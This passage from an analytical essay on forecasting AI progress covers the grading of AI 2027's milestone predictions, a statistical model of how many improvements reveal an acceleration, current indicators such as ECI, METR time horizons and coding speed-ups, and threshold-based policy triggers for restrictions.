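A scenario writer can also turn a story's milestones into questions for others to forecast. In 2023, Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute ran a workshop, AI Pathways, that combined scenarios with forecasts of this kind, and Metaculus published the findings. The Foresight Institute later used the same name for a separate project with two scenarios, one about controllable AI tools and the other about decentralised, defensive technology. The institute posted questions on Metaculus about key milestones from both scenarios and offered $5,000 for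 the best comments.

A comment prize encourages people to give reasons and objections, but it doesn't reward accuracy. The questions can still show whether the milestones happen and whether forecasters gave them sensible probabilities, but not whether either future would be desirable. A missed milestone also wouldn't prove that a path was impossible, because Foresight wrote about futures that people could choose, and they may choose something else.

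A missed milestone is more damaging to a scenario that aimed at predictive accuracy, as *AI 2027* did. The Metaculus series introduced in *Forecast AI 2027* has 16 questions on the scenario's milestones in AI ability, the race between America and China, and government oversight. Even good forecasts on all 16 would not test the scenario's account of what causes those milestones. For example, AI research might speed up on schedule because companies bought more chips, even if the feedback loop in the scenario was weak.

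Milestone forecasts can put an upper limit on a scenario's probability before any of them resolve. By the conjunction rule, if forecasters gave fifteen necessary milestones a 90% chance each and the sixteenth a 10% chance, the scenario could be at most 10% likely. A reader who thought it was 40% likely would have to explain why the 10% forecast was too low.

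## Telling early which path is under way

Forecasters can check a scenario's dated milestones as they fall due and use the results to correct the later dates. AI Futures Project does this with *AI 2027*. The group checked whether events were roughly following the scenario and how fast, then adjusted the remaining dates to match. It measures speed as a pace relative to the scenario, so if the scenario reaches some level in six months and progress actually takes nine, the pace is 67%.

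### Grading *AI 2027*

In February 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* estimated that progress in 2025 had moved at about 65% of the pace *AI 2027* predicted. The estimate combines test scores, time horizons, revenue, company valuations, computing power and how much AI sped up software research.

| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
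| Leading company's annualized revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's head start over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

Progress in time horizons was at 104% of the pace of a typical model run that matches the scenario, but at 66% of the pace of the curve in an erroneous graph that the group had shared. Whether the same measurements were on schedule or a third too slow therefore depended on which of the two they were compared with.

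The estimated pace also depends on how the predictions are averaged. Averaging by category gives 58% to 66%, while the 15 individual predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The group averaged by category because seven of the 15 predictions concern compute, which was mostly on schedule, and it did not want compute to dominate the result. That choice is reasonable, but weighting every prediction equally would have given a noticeably faster pace.

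In August 2026, AI Futures Project raised its estimate to roughly 70% to 90%. By then it had dropped the mid-2025 test scores, including the missed SWE-bench prediction, and the late-2025 compute predictions from its list, which may explain part of the rise. But revenue had also moved further ahead of the scenario.

The largest numerical miss was on public attention to AI, which had not risen in the group's chosen survey. The scenario also has China merging its AI projects by mid-2026, but the group has not heard of such a merger and thinks it would have. The group doubts that the leading American companies have reached the scenario's level of security, because they can't yet protect themselves against their own AI agents. The scenario's theme for early 2026, the automation of coding, held up well.

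The automated coder (AC) would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's pace and in early 2028 at 60%. Both dates fit a scenario that reaches AC about 20 months after its publication in April 2025, since 20/0.75 is about 27 months and 20/0.6 is about 33. By the same arithmetic, AC would arrive between about February and September 2027 for the range of 70% to 90%.

Dividing by the pace also lengthens the takeoff. In February, a pace of 65% turned the scenario's one-year takeoff into one lasting from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in compute and staff moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. This method assumes that if progress is slow before AC, it will also be slow afterwards. The grades can't test this, because every graded prediction concerns the time before AC. A reader of the blog Second Thoughts objected that *AI 2027* tells two stories, with fairly ordinary progress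 until early 2027 and a massive jump after that. Accurate predictions about the earlier period don't show that the jump will happen.

### Why the authors need outside graders

AI Futures Project chose the milestones and the weights. It also had to estimate the outcome for uplift, because nobody can observe uplift directly. That measure received a grade of only 17%. Second Thoughts argued that uplift was the most important part of the forecast and that the overall figure of 65% mostly reflected less relevant measures.

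Kokotajlo replied that the low grade came mainly from a wrong starting point. The group wrote the scenario before METR published its trial in which AI tools slowed programmers down. The group later estimated that uplift in late 2025 was about the same as it had originally estimated for early 2025.

The choice of starting point can greatly change how much of a predicted rise appears to have happened. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the scenario had uplift rising from 1.20 to 1.50, and the group now believes that it rose from 1.00 to 1.25. Uplift has then covered 0.05 of the predicted 0.30, or 17%, if measured from the old starting point, but 0.25, or 83%, if measured from the new one.

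In the same discussion, Lifland described the pace as 17% slower than predicted, which would make it 83% of the predicted pace. But he also said that the calculation used the old starting point, which fits a pace of 17% better than one of 83%. Because the two authors explain their own grade differently, someone else should recalculate it.

Outside graders aren't necessarily harsher. *Checking in on AI-2027* judged progress in mid-2025 to be only about a month behind the scenario. Outside grading helps because someone other than the forecaster chooses what to count. Outsiders can also supply milestones that a forecaster left out. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* spelled out what would have to happen for Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by early 2027 to come true, and gave the forecast about a 6% chance.

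Sarma and colleagues recommend independent testing of influential forecasting models, including attempts to break their main assumptions. The grading of forecasts also needs independent testing, since Kokotajlo uses the resulting pace as evidence for his own forecast. In August, he moved his date for AC one month earlier because of it.

### How many improvements reveal an acceleration

A pace below 100% is compatible with both steady and accelerating growth. Li and colleagues calculate how soon an ideal observer could tell the two apart, using their model in which software improves in separate steps at random times. Under steady growth, improvements keep arriving at the same average rate. Under acceleration, each improvement raises the natural logarithm of that rate by ℓ, where

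ℓ = ε · ln(1 + h)

and h is the size of an improvement, so h is 0.1 if each one makes software 10% better. The observer knows the starting rate and ℓ, sees the exact time of every improvement, and decides once, after n of them.

The evidence builds up slowly at first and then quickly. After k improvements, the logarithm of the rate differs by kℓ between the two hypotheses, and each wait adds evidence in proportion to the square of that difference. The total is

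S = ℓ² · (0² + 1² + … + (n − 1)²) ≈ ℓ²n³/3

The observer compares how well each hypothesis explains the waits by calculating a log-likelihood ratio, which is positive when acceleration explains them better. For small ℓ, this ratio roughly follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of √S. Its mean is S/2 if growth is accelerating and −S/2 if growth is steady. The observer makes a mistake when chance pushes the ratio across zero, which is √S/2 standard deviations from either mean. Limiting both kinds of error to 5% requires that distance to be z = 1.645. Setting √S/2 equal to z gives ℓ²n³ = 12z², or

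n ≈ (12z²)^(1/3) · ℓ^(−2/3)

With ε = 0.39, improvements of 10% give ℓ = 0.037 and n ≈ 29, and improvements of 1% give ℓ = 0.0039 and n ≈ 129. The exact minimum values of n are 30 and 130. The table uses exact values and the earlier starting pace of one doubling every 4.5 months.

| Each improvement | Number needed | Software by then | Pace by then | Average months until the decision | Average months left (5th to 95th percentile) |
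|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 3.6 times better | 1.7 times faster | 6.6 | 10.1 (9.4 to 10.8) |
| 10% | 30 | 17 times better | 3 times faster | 11.4 | 5.6 (4.4 to 6.9) |
| Doubling | 9 | 512 times better | 11 times faster | 17.3 | 1.7 (0.9 to 2.8) |
| Tenfold | 5 | 100,000 times better | 89 times faster | 24.9 | 0.3 (0.1 to 0.6) |

The last column shows the time until the equation reaches infinity. The observer can tell which path is under way much earlier when each improvement is small. If each improvement is 10%, 30 of them take an average of 11.4 months under acceleration and 18.6 months under steady growth, and the observer detects this gap. If each improvement is a doubling, software is about 500 times better by the time the observer can be confident.

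A real observer needs more improvements than this, partly because nobody knows the normal rate in advance. Li and colleagues suggest, without proof, that estimating the starting rate from the same waits requires about 1.59 times as many. If each improvement is 10%, the observer needs about 46, by which point software would be about 80 times better and only three months would be left on average.

The observer wouldn't know ℓ either, and no fixed number of improvements is enough to detect an arbitrarily slight acceleration. The observer therefore has to choose the smallest acceleration worth detecting. The formula also doesn't cover an acceleration that begins partway through the record.

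People outside the companies don't see each improvement. They see papers, model releases and test scores, which combine many improvements and omit others. This partial record can't reveal an acceleration sooner than a complete one would. Information from outside the forecasting model, such as a company's internal data on its experiments, might reveal it sooner.

### The indicators in late 2026

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) shows little sign of acceleration. The AI Futures Project assumes that each tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of points, so steady exponential growth appears as a straight line. In August 2026, the group estimated the current rate at 15 points a year. Epoch AI's estimates of the rate since 2024 are 14 to 15 points a year.

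METR, by contrast, estimates that Anthropic's models now improve 1.9 times as fast as before. Both findings could be right, because the ECI trend follows the best model from any company, and one company can speed up while the frontier as a whole advances steadily. Small accelerations are also hard to see on the ECI. If the pace rose by 31%, as it does over the first doubling in the worked example, the index would gain only about 1.5 extra points in four months.

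Time horizons are growing faster, but this doesn't clearly indicate a feedback loop. Their doubling time has averaged about seven months since 2019. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. This could be a single change from a slower exponential to a faster one, whereas a feedback loop would keep shortening the doubling time.

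The newest models are also too capable for METR's current tasks. METR considers time horizons above 16 hours unreliable with these tasks, so they can't confirm the growth that *AI 2027* implies. A model run that matches the scenario reaches an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. METR's best result in May was about three hours. Reaching 120 hours by December would take a doubling about every six weeks, whereas a doubling every four months would lead to only 12 hours.

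Measurements of coding speed disagree most. A METR study found that AI made programmers 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast. METR thought this was too low, because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. In Anthropic's staff surveys, the figure rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months. The 1.25 is a median for 30 heavy users of the company's coding tool and the 4 is a geometric mean, so the two aren't directly comparable.

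AI Futures Project argues that a constant tendency to exaggerate couldn't explain such rapid growth. That is a fair point, but the change in method could explain some of the growth, and Kokotajlo himself uses only a twofold speed-up.

OpenAI measures how much its research staff use AI agents, and Li and colleagues report that by mid-August 2026 the agents were running for 3.1 workdays for every human workday. The effect on research depends on how much an agent accomplishes in a workday. If it accomplished as much as a human, research labour would be 4.1 times as large, and progress would be about 53% faster under Forethought's median value for returns to parallel labour. Under the same value, progress would be only 8% faster if an agent accomplished a tenth as much. OpenAI also notes that growing compute complicates the comparison and that people still steer the work.

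None of these indicators can yet identify the path, but some future results would count strongly against particular paths.

| Indicator | Possible result | Path it would count against |
|---|---|---|
| ECI | Still about 15 points a year at the end of 2027 | A takeoff close to the schedule of *AI 2027* |
| Time horizon | Doublings lengthen towards a year | Steady or accelerating progress in coding |
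| Coding speed-up | Stays near 2 through 2027 | An AC before 2028 |
| Software progress with compute held fixed, after full automation | Each doubling takes longer than the last | A self-sustaining feedback loop |

Research can speed up before full automation even if r is low, so only the last row tests whether r is above 1. METR's figure of 1.9 is therefore evidence against the view that AI barely helps AI research, but weak evidence about the takeoff that would follow. Cunningham and colleagues' feedback condition addresses the strength of the loop more directly, although its inputs include the disputed survey figures.

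People also disagree about what the indicators mean. Epoch AI points out that some forecasters expect human-level AI to arrive late because they distrust test scores as a measure of progress, not because they expect scores to rise slowly. Further high scores would therefore give them little reason to change their minds.

The blog Second Thoughts first claimed that people who expect explosive progress and those who expect a slower, more complicated transition make the same predictions until AI is extremely capable. Lifland objected that careful experiments could separate the two views earlier, and the blog revised its claim to say that the predictions do not differ "much". Still, Lifland doesn't expect a quick answer, and AI Futures Project thought it would be hard to be highly confident by the end of 2026 about whether a takeoff will begin in 2027. Another year of data should normally narrow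 the forecasts, but the group warns that slow progress could widen them by moving probability into later, less predictable years.

### Setting a trigger

Governments can choose in advance which results would make them change their plans. Sarma and colleagues suggest reassessing long timelines when AI can complete several-week software projects without help. They would base security rules on AI's abilities and employment policy on changes in the labour market. Yearly reviews would be too slow for a takeoff in the late 2020s. AI companies are best placed to measure how much of their own research is automated, but each has reasons not to be the only one publishing the results, since doing so could attract regulation.

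A usable trigger specifies who measures, how often, and which estimate counts. METR's central estimate of 1.9 would cross a threshold of 1.5, but the lowest figure METR would accept, 1.3, would not. If the rule didn't specify which to use, officials would have to argue about it just when they needed to decide whether to act. Companies could also try to keep the measured number down to avoid restrictions.

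A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but misses more takeoffs. In the earlier example, restrictions cost 10 units and prevent 100 units of harm in a fast takeoff, which one adviser gives a 2% chance and the other a 20% chance. Suppose an indicator of the pace of progress averages 1 if growth is steady and 2 if a fast takeoff is beginning, with a standard deviation of 0.4.

| Rule | False alarms if growth is steady | Fast takeoffs missed | Net benefit at 2% | Net benefit at 20% |
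|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict now | 100% | 0% | −8 | 10 |
| Restrict above 1.2 | 31% | 2% | −1.3 | 15.1 |
| Restrict above 1.5 | 11% | 11% | 0.6 | 15.3 |
| Restrict above 1.8 | 2% | 31% | 1.0 | 12.3 |

The advisers disagreed about immediate restrictions, but both can accept a trigger at 1.5 or 1.8 if the alarm comes early enough. If the wait means restrictions prevent only 50 units of harm, the trigger at 1.5 has a net benefit of −0.3 for the first adviser and 6.3 for the second. The first would then reject the trigger, and the second would rather restrict at once for a benefit of 10.

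More frequent checks produce more false alarms. If the government took an independent reading every month and acted on the first one above 1.5, it would have a 74% chance of a false alarm in a year of steady growth. Requiring two high readings in a row would cut that to 11%, but delay any response by at least a month. In practice, the same flawed test could produce several high readings in a row, so checking a different indicator would be a better safeguard than repeating the first.

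Preparations that take a long time have to start before the evidence is strong. A government that needs twelve months to put safeguards in place would probably be late in every row of the detection table, even with an ideal observer. Accepting a 20% error rate instead of 5% would give it more time. By the formula, the observer would then need about 83 improvements of 1%, leaving 12 months on average, or 18 improvements of 10%, leaving almost nine months.

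The acceptable error rate should therefore depend on the cost of acting. The cheap preparations in the earlier example don't need a trigger, because they are worthwhile on either adviser's estimate. For restrictions that cost ten times as much, waiting for a second indicator makes sense if the expected delay is short. If the delay would use up most of the time in which restrictions could work, the government has to accept more false alarms or find a measure that takes effect sooner.
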